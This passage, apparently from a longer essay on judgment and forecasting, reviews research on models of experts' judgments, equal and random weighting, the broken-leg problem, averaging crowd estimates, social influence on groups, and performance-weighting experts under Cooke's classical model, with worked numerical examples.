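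The experiment differs from ordinary judgmental bootstrapping. The participants were not experts, the only cue in each model was the month, and each curve was used only to revise the twelve estimates that had produced it, not tested on new cases. Part of the gain came from an assumption that Hardy and colleagues added, that temperatures change gradually from month to month. Replacing each estimate with the average of the estimates for the months before and after it worked about as well. Neither method could correct a participant who believed that July is hot in Sydney, because smoothing keeps the overall seasonal pattern of the estimates.

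### Bankruptcy and badly scaled cues

The best-known case of judges beating their own models comes from a study of bank lending. As Dawes recounts, Libby (1976) gave 43 loan officers five financial ratios, which the officers had asked for, for each of 60 firms. Half of the firms had gone bankrupt within three years of the accounts. On average, the officers classified 44.4 firms correctly and their models classified 43.3. The difference was small but statistically significant, and 77% of the officers beat their own models. Libby suggested that bootstrapping might fail when highly skilled experts predict a reliable outcome. The officers were also fairly consistent, so a model had relatively little noise to remove. According to Armstrong, they gave the same answer 89% of the time when Libby repeated ten of the firms.

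Goldberg (1976) noticed that many of the ratios were highly skewed, with most firms close together and a few far away. Suppose that most firms have a ratio between 1 and 3, but one has a ratio of 40. A weighted sum gives every additional unit the same weight, so the step from 3 to 40 counts more than eighteen times as much as the step from 1 to 3, but a loan officer may regard anything above 3 as safe. Goldberg rescaled the ratios to make their distributions more normal and fitted the models again. This time 72% of the models beat their officers.

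The reanalysis weakens Libby's explanation, because the same officers and firms produced the opposite result once the cues were on a better scale. It also shows that the verdict can easily change when judge and model are so close. Goldberg fitted and tested his models on the same 60 firms, so his result does not show that the models would have won on new ones. But this problem with the cues is easier to prevent than most, because an analyst can plot them before building the model and see that a ratio is skewed without knowing which firms failed.

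Later work on bankruptcy suggests that rescaling may not recover everything the experts do. Kim and McLeod (1999), in *Expert, linear models, and nonlinear models of expert decision making*, compared linear models of experts with nonlinear ones, which allow for more complicated patterns. The nonlinear models captured some valid strategy that the linear ones missed. One linear model and two nonlinear models matched the experts' overall average, but the most accurate expert, who can be identified only in hindsight, beat every model.

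### The broken leg

A formula can also fail because it leaves out a decisive fact. Psychologists call this the broken-leg problem, after Meehl. Armstrong explains it with a racehorse. A model of an expert's bets might combine the horse's past times, its jockey and the length of the race, and do well for years. If the horse has broken its leg, anyone looking at it can see that those cues no longer matter, but the model will keep using them.

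Regression cannot solve this problem, because it can estimate a cue's weight only from cases in which the cue varies. If no horse in the original sample had a broken leg, regression cannot estimate the effect of one. Armstrong remarks that a good analyst would have included a cue for the horse's health. That would cover broken legs, but not other rare events that nobody thought to list.

The usual objection to letting the expert override the model is that people see exceptions too often. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary cases with a yes-or-no outcome, in which the formula is right 70% of the time, and ten broken-leg cases, in which it is always wrong. The formula gets 700 of the 1,010 right. An expert who reverses its answer only in the ten real exceptions raises the total to 710. If the expert also reverses 100 ordinary cases chosen no better than at random, 70 correct answers become wrong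 and 30 wrong ones become right, so the total falls to 670. In this example, the overrides do more harm than good once the expert sees more than 25 false exceptions, or two and a half for every real one.

Hardy and colleagues provide some evidence on how well people make such adjustments. They gave some participants an American city's temperature curve, which the participants could leave alone or change to suit the city they were estimating. For other American cities, where the curve was already a good guide, the changes made forecasts worse on average. For cities in the southern hemisphere, the changes had little overall effect. The tenth of participants who knew most about weather also made the American forecasts slightly worse, but they greatly improved the southern ones. They presumably knew that the seasons had to be reversed, which is close to what Meehl called a broken leg, a single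 fact that makes the model's usual answer badly wrong.

This analysis was exploratory, and the curves came from recorded temperatures, not from a model of anyone's judgments. Still, it supports letting people override a model only when they know a specific reason why it does not apply. They can improve on the model in that case, but the same people do harm when they adjust a forecast that is already good. Hardy and colleagues suggest discouraging small adjustments, citing earlier work by Fildes and Goodwin, who thought this would save time without reducing accuracy. Armstrong mentions a similar rule of using the model until there is a relevant change that it does not include.

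Armstrong also writes that no researchers have found the broken-leg problem to be serious. This is weak reassurance, because the usual studies would be unlikely to detect a serious problem. Most of them give judges a paper profile containing the same cues as the formula, so the judges cannot notice anything else. A fact that matters in one case out of 200 also hardly affects a correlation across all 200. If that one case is a suicidal caller, average accuracy is a poor measure of the harm the mistake does.

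Some of the models' largest losses are harder to explain. In a study by Grebstein (1963), judges estimated people's IQs from their scores on the Rorschach inkblot test. Kaufmann and Wittmann list losses of .17 and .14 for models of clinicians, and .19 for models of students. The students beat their models by as much as the clinicians did, so expertise is unlikely to be the reason. Perhaps the profiles contained a pattern that most people could see but a weighted sum could not express. However, the study had only 30 profiles for ten cues, and in another Rorschach task with 78 patients, the models gained .05.

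### Wrong cues, applied consistently

Besides omitting something that matters, as in the broken-leg problem, a model can include something irrelevant because the expert wrongly believes it matters. Werner and colleagues (1984), whose study Armstrong describes, asked 15 psychiatrists to predict which of 40 psychiatric patients would become violent. The psychiatrists treated suspiciousness as a warning sign. It correlated .49 with their predictions but −.03 with actual assaults in the week after admission. Previous assaults and hostility were better predictors.

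A model of these psychiatrists would rely on suspiciousness for every patient. Armstrong warns that such a model may be less accurate than the expert because it applies the wrong rule more consistently. But the lens model equation implies that an invalid cue makes both the expert and the model less accurate. The model does worse than the expert only if the whole policy is backwards or if the expert knows something useful that the formula leaves out.

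The results for predicting violence fit this account. In a closely related 1983 study, Werner, Rose and Yesavage had 15 psychiatrists and 15 psychologists predict violence among 40 male patients in their first week in hospital. Kaufmann and Wittmann calculate that models of these judges were more accurate than the judges by .06. For five social workers who made the same kind of prediction, the gain was .03.

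For the same reason, a wrong cue alone cannot explain the models' one loss in Armstrong's tally. Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman (2000) studied 116 interviewers who had assessed 26,197 conscripts to the Israeli military. The interviewers' overall ratings correlated .230 with the conscripts' later disciplinary records, against .216 for the models. Armstrong points out that the interviewers gave higher ratings to conscripts who seemed independent, although there is little reason to expect independence to prevent desertion or imprisonment. But the interviewers had rated each conscript's "probability of success", which is a different question. For their ratings to beat the models, they must also have noticed something relevant in the interviews that the six cues did not capture.

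Even when a model is more accurate overall, consistent mistakes can be worse for the people they affect. An erratic psychiatrist will sometimes overlook suspiciousness, so a suspicious but harmless patient has some chance of a correct assessment. The model will rate that patient as more dangerous every time. People who learn which cues a formula rewards may also try to manipulate them, a problem that also arises when developers score AI answers with rubrics. But a formula's weights are visible, so a hospital with records of actual assaults can check and correct them, which is much harder to do with a psychiatrist's intuition. Without such records, the hospital can't distinguish the mistaken weight on suspiciousness from the weight on a valid cue.

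In the worst case, the expert's way of combining the cues has no value. Dawes describes a study in which Einhorn (1972) asked three pathologists to examine biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, code the features they saw and rate the overall severity of the disease. All the patients later died, and the severity ratings had virtually no correlation with how long they had survived. Yet the coded features did predict survival when Einhorn estimated their weights from the survival times. The pathologists had identified relevant features but weighted them badly, and a model of their ratings reproduced those weights. Kaufmann and Wittmann put the gain from modelling the pathologists at −.01.

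## Why equal and random weights also beat experts

One explanation for why judgmental bootstrapping works is that the formula extracts an expert's valid principles. If so, a formula with the expert's weights should beat one with arbitrary weights. Both formulas are perfectly consistent, so comparing them tests only the weights. Dawes made this comparison and withdrew the explanation in 1972, although he admitted that he was not quite ready to abandon it altogether.

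### Ten thousand random formulas

Dawes used data from earlier studies with known outcomes. He standardised the cues to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and reversed them where necessary so that higher values should predict higher outcomes. A research assistant's program then drew a random number from a bell curve for each cue and used the number's absolute value as the weight. The program built 10,000 such formulas for each dataset.

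Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the full comparison in 1974. The table shows the correlations with the outcome, as Dawes reported them in 1979. The first three columns of figures are averages.

| Task and judges | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, new cases | Regression, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis, clinicians | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
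| Graduate grades, Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| The same grades, Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings, Oregon admissions committee | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Value of ellipses, laboratory participants | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

Random weights did better than the judges' own weights in three rows and worse in two. Two of those five differences were only .01, and the two rows on graduate grades share one random-weight result because they use the same students and cues. Dawes's later statement that random weights did about as well as the experts' weights fits the table better than his 1972 statement that random weights outperformed them. The judges' weights beat random weights most clearly in the ellipse task, where participants saw the true value after every estimate and could learn how much each dimension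 mattered.

Equal weights beat the models of the judges in every row, and they are easier to use because the analyst needs no record of an expert's past judgments. Only five of the 29 clinicians did better than equal weights, and none of the students who predicted grades did. The average of all 29 clinicians' judgments correlated .35 with the diagnosis, about the same as the sum of the test scores.

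The Oregon admissions case has the widest gap, with a correlation of .19 for the committee and .48 for equal weights, but the comparison is unfair to the committee in two ways. The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, while the one for equal weights apparently comes from all 111. The faculty could also rate only students the committee had admitted, so the applicants it rated lowest are missing, which narrows the range of its ratings and tends to lower their correlation with anything else. This problem did not affect the students who predicted grades, but equal weights beat them too.

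In the Oregon data, equal weights also did better than regression, which scored .38 on new cases. Dawes had estimated the regression weights from only half the sample, or about 55 students. He advised having at least 15 or 20 cases per cue before expecting regression weights to beat equal ones on new cases. The Oregon data had about 18 per cue, and the data on graduate grades had nine at most. The psychiatric data, with 861 patients and 11 scores, had 78 per cue, and regression clearly beat equal weights there, by .46 to .34.

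### Why the weights matter so little

Suppose an admissions office has two uncorrelated, standardised cues, a test score X and a grade average Y. One formula, X + 2Y, gives the grade average twice the weight of the test score, and the other, 2X + Y, does the reverse. The covariance of the two sums is 1×2 + 2×1 = 4, and the variance of each is 1² + 2² = 5, so their correlation is 4/5, or .80. If the cues correlate *r* with each other, the correlation between the formulas becomes (4 + 5*r*)/(5 + 4*r*).

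| Correlation between X and Y | X + 2Y with 2X + Y | X + 2Y with X + Y |
|---|---|---|
| .5 | .93 | .98 |
| 0 | .80 | .95 |
| −.5 | .50 | .87 |
| −.8 | 0 | .71 |

Any formula with positive weights gives a high score to an applicant who is strong on both cues and a low score to one who is weak on both. The choice of weights matters mainly for applicants who are strong on one cue and weak on the other. Such applicants are less common when the cues are positively correlated, as test scores and grades often are.

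The best formula's errors are uncorrelated with every cue, so the accuracy of any other weighted sum is the best formula's accuracy multiplied by the correlation between the two. If the best formula is X + 2Y, the cues are uncorrelated, and the formula correlates .50 with the outcome, then the equally weighted sum X + Y correlates .47 with the outcome and the reversed sum 2X + Y correlates .40. If the cues correlate .5, those figures rise to .49 and .46. Dawes borrowed the term "flat maximum" to describe how little accuracy changes around the best weights.

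The choice of weights matters even less when there are more cues. Samuel Wilks proved in 1938 that, given enough positively correlated cues, almost any set of positive weights produces nearly the same predictions. As the analyst adds up the cues, what they have in common accumulates, while the parts unique to each cue partly cancel.

Equal weights do better than random ones for much the same reason that an average of judges does better than the individual judges. Each random formula gives some cues too much weight and others too little. Averaging all 10,000 formulas cancels these differences, leaving weights very close to equal. Averaging several imperfect predictors usually raises the correlation with the outcome. For example, if two uncorrelated cues each correlate .40 with the outcome, their sum correlates .80/√2, or .57, with it.

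In *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, Wainer (1976) tried to calculate how much accuracy is lost by ignoring the best weights even when the analyst knows them. If standardised cues are uncorrelated, the share of the outcome's variance lost on each cue is the squared difference between the weight used and the best one. Wainer assumed that the best weights were equally likely to fall anywhere between .25 and .75, and that the analyst used .5 for all of them. He put the expected loss at 1/96 of the variance per cue, but his calculation omits a factor of two, and the correct figure is 1/48, or about 2%. With three such cues, the best formula would explain about 81% of the variance on average (a correlation of .90) and equal weights about 75% (.87). The loss is still small, but real tasks rarely offer three independent cues this strong.

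Wainer's argument about new data is more widely useful. Regression weights usually become less accurate on new cases because they partly fit the noise in the original sample, and a few extreme cases can pull them away from their true values. Weights that aren't estimated from data avoid both problems. Examiners have long relied on such weights without calling them a model. As a colleague of Wainer's pointed out, a test score is usually the sum of the item scores, and elaborate weighting seldom improves it much.

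The flat maximum is another reason to heed Hoffman's warning against treating a formula as a description of the judge's thinking. Many different weights reproduce a judge's answers almost equally well, so the fitted ones may not show what the judge cares about.

### When the weights do matter

A weight with the wrong sign can reduce a model's accuracy far more than one of the wrong size. Suppose three uncorrelated cues each correlate .40 with the outcome. Their sum correlates .69 with it, but if the analyst subtracts one of them, the correlation falls to .23.

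Equal weights also do badly when one cue contains most of the information. If one cue correlates .50 with the outcome, and three others are unrelated to the outcome, to that cue and to one another, the equally weighted sum of all four correlates only .25 with the outcome. Wainer's assumptions exclude this case because he thought analysts should discard cues with very small weights, but they can do so only if they know which cues those are. Weak or redundant scores may help to explain why equal weights lost to regression in the psychiatric data. In 1972 Dawes did not yet know how weak a cue has to be before including it does harm, and he planned to study that question next.

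Predicting bankruptcy may be another case with a dominant cue. In Libby's study of bank lending, Dawes found that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone correctly classified 48 of the 60 firms. Only nine of the 43 loan officers did better. Dawes did not explain why he chose this ratio, and if he picked it after seeing which firms had failed, its success is less impressive.

When cues are negatively correlated, the choice of weights can matter even if every sign is right. In the table above, the two formulas' scores are uncorrelated when the cues correlate −.8. The Denver police faced a version of this problem when choosing a bullet. Most of the available bullets were worse than some other bullet on stopping effectiveness or harm and no better on the other. Dawes noted that this left only eight, and that any set of weights would have picked one of them. But among those eight, a bullet that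 was better at stopping an attacker was also more harmful, so the choice depended entirely on the weights. Equal weighting was a political compromise in that case, and the flat maximum does not justify it.

No weighted sum works well if one cue determines whether another raises or lowers the outcome. A drug might help patients who have a certain mutation and harm those who do not. If half the patients have it and the two effects are equally large, the dose has no overall correlation with recovery, and no weight on the dose will improve the prediction. Dawes therefore limited his claim to cues that are "conditionally monotone", meaning that a higher value predicts a higher outcome whatever the values of the other cues. The cues in the rule for valuing ellipses met this condition even though they interacted.

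The cues also need comparable units. Dawes compares an applicant who has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with one who has 680 and 3.7. Adding the raw numbers gives 753.3 and 683.7, so the grades hardly count. If the standard deviations among applicants are 75 points on the test and 0.25 in grades, the first applicant is 0.93 standard deviations ahead on the test but 1.6 behind on grades. Equal weights favour the second applicant when both cues are measured in standard deviations.

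### Random weights in hiring

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, repeated the test on hiring decisions and added a second kind of random formula to measure how much inconsistency reduces accuracy. Psychologists with doctoral-level training had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at a financial services company and a food retailer. The assessments included interviews, group discussions, a simulated in-tray, and tests of personality and cognitive ability. Each candidate received ratings on seven dimensions, such as leadership and motivation, which the psychologist combined into an overall rating. The outcome to be predicted was a supervisor's rating of the candidate's job performance.

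Yu and Kuncel first drew seven random weights between 0 and 0.5 and applied the same set to every candidate. They then drew a new set for each candidate, which removes any consistency. They repeated both procedures 10,000 times in each of three samples. The table gives the correlations with job performance, and those for random weights are averages over the repetitions.

| Method | Financial company, 231 candidates | Food retailer, 195 candidates | Food retailer, 421 candidates |
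|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall ratings | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| New random weights for each candidate | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| One set of random weights for all | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Equal weights | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Regression weights | .25 | .40 | .30 |

At the financial company, a fixed set of random weights beat the psychologists in 77% of the runs, though by very little on average. At the retailer, it beat them in every run. Predictions from even the least accurate of the 10,000 sets correlated .20 with performance in the smaller sample and .15 in the larger one.

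The regression figures are too high because Yu and Kuncel fitted and tested the weights on the same candidates. The usual statistical adjustment for seven estimated weights lowers the figures to about .18, .36 and .27, and accuracy on new candidates would probably be lower still. At the financial company, regression may therefore have had no real advantage over equal weights.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. Equal weights should be at least as accurate as the average random set, but at the retailer they appear slightly less accurate, even though Yu and Kuncel report that random sets beat equal weights in only about a third of the runs. In the smaller retail sample, the psychologists and the redrawn weights both have a correlation of .16, yet the psychologists reportedly beat the redrawn weights 91.5% of the time. If they did, their true correlation was probably nearer .20.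 Neither discrepancy is large enough to close the gap between the psychologists and the fixed weights at the retailer.

Yu and Kuncel conclude that inconsistency "does drastically damage" the experts' accuracy. The fixed and redrawn weights differ only in consistency, so the drop from .34 to .16 shows how much inconsistency can reduce accuracy. Psychologists did about as well as the redrawn weights, but that does not show that they change their weights as erratically. The redrawn weights did not have to add up to the same total, so two candidates with identical ratings could get very different scores because one happened to draw larger weights. A psychologist who gives more weight to leadership in one case and to motivation in the next does not make that mistake.

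Other explanations could account for part of the gap. Each psychologist assessed only about nine to fourteen candidates on average, too few for Yu and Kuncel to measure individual accuracy, so the correlations pool the ratings of strict and lenient assessors. If the companies hired mainly candidates with high overall ratings, the psychologists also had the same handicap as the Oregon committee. But the psychologists may have had information that the formulas didn't use, including candidates' CVs and their results in individual exercises, and they still didn't predict better. In a meta-analysis of hiring and university admissions, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues also found that predictions lost accuracy when people combined the information by overall impression, even if they knew the job and the organisation well.

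### What the experts contribute

All these formulas depend on people who know the subject to choose the cues, decide whether each one should raise or lower the prediction, and often turn observations into numbers. The seven ratings in Yu and Kuncel's random formulas were human judgments of how the candidates had performed. Dawes argued that experts are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it". He compared them to chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than weaker experts but know which ones to look at.

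Dawes's main example was Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, in which the features the pathologists coded predicted survival but their overall ratings did not. The ratings' correlations with survival were tiny, and some ran in the wrong direction. The study supports Dawes's point about coding but weakens his assumption that experts know which way the cues point. If the pathologists had weighted positively correlated features in the right direction, even poorly chosen weights should have given their ratings some accuracy. Noise alone cannot explain the failure, since models of the pathologists did no better. The pathologists may have had some directions wrong, or given too much weight to features unrelated to survival. In either case, an equal-weights formula built on their advice might also have failed.

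Experts' overall impressions can still improve predictions. For the Israeli conscripts, models of the interviewers did slightly worse than the interviewers. But in *Making decisions from an interview* (2000), Ganzach, Kluger and Klayman analysed the same data and found that a different mechanical combination of the interviewers' ratings beat their overall judgment, and that using the combination and the judgment together was most accurate. An organisation could therefore ask interviewers for separate ratings and an overall impression, and treat the impression as one more cue.

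The direction of a cue is the hardest part of the formula to check without outcomes. Wainer suggests running a regression to find cues that are weak or have an unexpected sign, but this requires known outcomes. Without them, the analyst has to trust the experts, and a formula based on the psychiatrists who considered suspiciousness a sign of violence would have given it the same weight as previous assaults. A rubric for AI answers likewise depends on whoever wrote its criteria. Consulting more experts helps if they disagree about a cue, because the analyst then knows to check it or leave it out, but it doesn't reveal a mistake they all make.

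## Averaging and sharpening the forecasts of many people

Averaging can remove judges' noise completely only if their random errors are independent, and often they are not. Two economists may study different data but trust the same faulty model, so their errors partly overlap. A short formula shows how much this overlap limits the benefit of averaging.

### The error of an average

Suppose every judge has the same bias, b, and a random error with variance v, and that the random errors of any two judges have correlation r. Averaging n judges leaves the bias at b. The variance of the sum of their random errors is made up of n variances, each equal to v, and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rv. Dividing that total by n² gives the variance of the average, so the expected squared error is

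b² + v·(r + (1 − r)/n)

Only the part divided by n shrinks as more judges join. With b = 4 and v = 100, the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is:

| Judges averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8 | 10.8 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 6.8 | 8.7 |

At r = 0.3, averaging ten judges reduces the typical error from about 10.8 to 7.3, and no number of judges can bring it below about 6.8. Even an unlimited crowd has as much random error as the average of 1/r, or about 3.3, independent judges. Finding judges whose errors are less correlated can therefore reduce the error more than adding judges. If r were 0.1, ten judges would have a typical error of 5.9, which is lower than a crowd of any size could reach at r = 0.3.

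Both b and r describe shared error, but each needs a different correction. The bias is the same on every question, so an analyst can estimate it from past forecasts. Huang, Broomell and Golman, in *Getting More Wisdom from the Crowd*, point out that the analyst can then shift each judge's forecasts by that judge's average past error. In the example, this would lower the floor from 6.8 to 5.5. Correlated error is harder to correct because its direction changes. The economists' faulty model may lead them to overestimate inflation one year and underestimate it the next, so no constant adjustment can correct both errors.

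### The diversity identity

The formula describes what to expect over many questions. Rearranging the earlier split of squared error into bias and variance gives an identity that holds exactly on any single question:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − diversity

In the diversity prediction theorem, diversity means the variance of the answers. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) use that name for the theorem in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*.

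The identity compares the crowd with its average member, so the crowd can still be less accurate than its best member. Adding diversity makes the crowd more accurate only if the average individual squared error rises by less than diversity does. If three people answer 50, 60 and 70 and the truth is 50, the squared error of their average is 100. If a fourth person joins and answers 140, the average becomes 80 and its squared error rises to 900. Diversity rises from about 67 to 1,250, but the average individual squared error rises from about 167 to 2,150.

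A crowd's average can even be less accurate than most of its members' guesses. Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts about Switzerland. The ordinary mean was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21.3% of cases, because a few enormous guesses had pulled it far too high. Those guesses also inflated the average individual squared error, so the mean's squared error could still be below that average, as the identity requires, even though most guesses were closer to the truth.

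Lorenz and colleagues preferred the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the guesses and converts the result back. For guesses of 10, 100 and 1,000, the ordinary mean is 370 and the geometric mean is 100. On the logarithmic scale, the average beat the individual in 77.1% of cases.

| Question | True value | Mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inhabitants of Switzerland per square kilometre | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
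| Length of the Swiss-Italian border, km | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

The geometric mean was the better average, but it did not remove the error the students shared. It was too low on all six questions in the experiment, by 12% to 55%. Most of the students underestimated the length of the border, for example, and asking thousands more like them would probably not have helped.

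### Seeing other people's answers

Lorenz and colleagues tested what happens when judges learn one another's estimates. Students worked in groups of 12, each in a separate cubicle, and answered every question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's mean on some questions, every member's estimates on others, and no information about the other members' answers on the rest. The experimenters paid them for accuracy but not for agreeing.

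When students could see other people's answers, their estimates converged, but the groups' collective error did not fall significantly. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range. An observer counting outwards from the middle of the sorted estimates had to include about one more person on each side to enclose it than in groups that could not see others' answers. The students became more confident as well. Someone consulting such a group could easily mistake its close agreement and high confidence for accuracy.

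Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that exchanging information had improved individual estimates. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, answered that this follows from the diversity identity. If the crowd's error stays the same and diversity falls, average individual error must fall by the same amount. If the four judges in the earlier example all moved to their mean of 58, their average squared error would drop from 84 to 64, while the crowd's squared error would stay at 64.

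Both sides can therefore be right about the same data. People who will act on their own estimates gain from seeing the others', but an organisation that planned to average the estimates gains nothing and loses sight of disagreement that would have given it a reason to be careful. It can prevent this by recording everyone's estimate before they talk.

### When discussion helps

The students in Zurich saw numbers without the reasons behind them. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let people discuss their answers. They asked 5,180 people at a public event to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The audience first answered eight questions alone, then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

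Navajas and colleagues found that the average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's initial answers. But a single group's answer was no better than the average of five initial answers, and two groups did no better than ten individuals. The gain appeared only when the researchers averaged the answers of several groups that had not heard one another.

Discussion changed two parts of the error formula. Group answers were less biased than the averages of the members' first answers, which lowers the minimum error for any crowd. Members also moved closer together, so their errors probably became more correlated within each group, but mistakes could not spread between groups. Averaging across groups kept the lower bias and cancelled much of the remaining error. The average of the revised answers of five people from five different groups was more accurate than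 the average of all the initial answers. A second try does not explain the improvement, since error fell by less than 3% on the questions that nobody had discussed.

The experiment had thousands of participants, but groups discussed only four questions, so it is much better evidence about this audience than about questions in general. The groups may also simply have ignored absurd guesses. To check this, Navajas and colleagues applied seven rules to the members' first answers, including taking the median and weighting the average by confidence. The groups' actual answers were more accurate than those any of the rules produced. In a smaller laboratory version with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their agreement.

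Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2025), in *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, moved the discussions to online chatrooms, where they could read what people wrote. They told 30 groups of four to break each problem into smaller estimates and another 30 to share their initial numbers and combine them however they liked. The groups that broke problems down had slightly less error, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. No groups in this experiment worked without instructions, so telling people to pool numbers may have made them worse. In a further experiment, people who broke problems down in groups improved more than people who did so alone. Some of that advantage may come from ordinary averaging, because a person in a group has also heard three other opinions.

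Other studies examine who influences whom. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* describes an online experiment by University of Pennsylvania researchers in which group estimates improved when influence was spread evenly and got worse when a few members were central. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, argue that this depends on the first guesses. In their reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 participants, groups tended to become more accurate after interacting if their first guesses had a long tail of extreme values, as in Zurich, but interaction was more likely to make them less accurate if the guesses were closer to a bell curve.

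They explain the pattern with a model in which one randomly chosen member gets extra weight. A few absurdly high guesses ruin the simple average, and the chosen member is unlikely to have made one of them. But the model measures only how often the group gets closer to the truth, not how far off it is when it fails. By expected squared error, equal weights would always win in this model as long as the variance is finite, because favouring a random member increases the variance without changing the bias. The median or the geometric mean would also limit the damage from absurd guesses, without putting one person in charge.

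### Weighting experts by their record

So far every judge has counted equally. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who has worked on risk at Delft University of Technology, developed what he called the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who have shown that they know how uncertain they should be.

For each unknown quantity, every expert gives a median, a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Some of the questions are calibration questions from the expert's own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The analyst uses these to score each expert on statistical accuracy and informativeness. Statistical accuracy measures how closely the true values match the expected split, with about 5% below the low value, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the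 high value, and 5% above. Informativeness is higher for narrower ranges, and is included because an expert could capture almost every true value by giving enormous ranges. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight and gives no weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy falls below a threshold.

Experts often give inaccurate probabilities. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collected 49 studies on subjects from volcanoes to food prices after Brexit. Only 133 of the 516 experts gave probabilities that passed a standard test of accuracy.

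Cooke and colleagues calculated performance weights from about 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights achieved a higher combined score than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies because they produced narrower ranges. Equal weights were slightly better on statistical accuracy alone. The advantage of performance weights was largest in studies where a single expert received all the weight, so the method was choosing one judge more than averaging several.

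A later version of the work extended the data to 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. For single best estimates, *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that performance weighting improved on a plain average of the experts' medians by 65%. Combining the experts' whole probability distributions with equal weights, and then taking the median, gave a 46% improvement, so much of the gain did not come from the weights.

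The percentages also make the improvements sound larger than they are. In the 2019 version, a 58% improvement meant that the plain average was typically 1.58 times as far from the truth, so the better method reduced the distance by 37%. If the 2020 figures use the same definition, the full method reduced the distance by 39% and equally weighted distributions reduced it by 32%. Performance weights would then reduce the remaining distance by about 12%. In the 2019 version, Cooke and colleagues do not describe using separate test questions for this comparison, so even 12% may be too high.

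The benefit of combining distributions is clearest when experts disagree sharply. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging their limits gives a range from 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their distributions instead keeps both possibilities and shows that the panel is very uncertain.

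### The dispute over equal weights

Cooke and colleagues argue that anyone who weights experts equally must believe that differences in their scores are luck. They tested this belief by shuffling the answers within each panel 1,000 times, so that each imaginary expert received a random mixture of real experts' answers. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average statistical accuracy would exceed 95% of the shuffled results in about two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, which indicates that some experts really are better than others at judging uncertainty.

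Equal weighting may still be justified despite this finding, because even when experts differ in skill, their records may be too short to show reliably who is better. Regression weights are unreliable for the same reason when an analyst estimates them from too few cases. Cooke and colleagues' own study of melting ice sheets, which had 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, shows how unstable performance weights can be. When the researchers left out different sets of three questions, eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the weight ranged from none to all of the total.

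Huang and colleagues propose a test for whether to trust estimated weights. The analyst finds the combination of biases, variances and correlations that best fits the judges' records, among those that would make the simple average at least as accurate as the weighted one. If records like the real ones would have a probability below 5% under that combination, the analyst can use the weights. Otherwise, the analyst keeps the simple average.

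The test requires a lot of evidence before it favors unequal weights, so it avoids bad weights partly by rejecting some good ones. For example, suppose two unbiased judges have error variances of 1 and 4, and their errors correlate 0.2. The best weights are 86% for the better judge and 14% for the other. They give an expected squared error of 0.91, against 1.45 for the simple average. Even the better judge alone would do better than the average. But when Huang and colleagues simulated ten judgments from each judge, the test returned a probability of 34%, and the analyst would have kept equal weights.

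Huang and colleagues then applied the test to the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. About 32 past forecasts per person were enough to justify the best estimated weights for inflation, and about 48 for unemployment. More may be needed in practice. The researchers left out the crisis years of 2008 and 2009, and a forecaster who does well in calm years may do badly in the next crisis. They also filled in missing forecasts by assuming that people's deviations from the average partly persisted, and they tested the weights on randomly chosen forecasts instead of later ones.

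Only two of the 49 panels in Cooke and colleagues' collection had as many as 32 calibration questions, and more than half had ten or fewer. Weights based on so few questions can still be useful, because the number needed depends on how much the judges differ. The best and worst experts on Cooke's panels often differed enormously in statistical accuracy, and a short record may be enough to exclude someone whose ranges almost never contain the truth, but it is much weaker evidence for choosing between two good experts. Analysts can also weight people by the logical coherence of their probabilities, which they can check without knowing any outcomes.

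### Extremizing

An average of probability forecasts can be too cautious even if every forecaster is reasonable. Suppose two analysts start with even odds that a government will fall. One hears that a coalition partner is leaving, the other hears separately that the finance minister has resigned, and each raises the probability to 0.70. Their average is also 0.70, but someone who knew both facts should give a higher probability.

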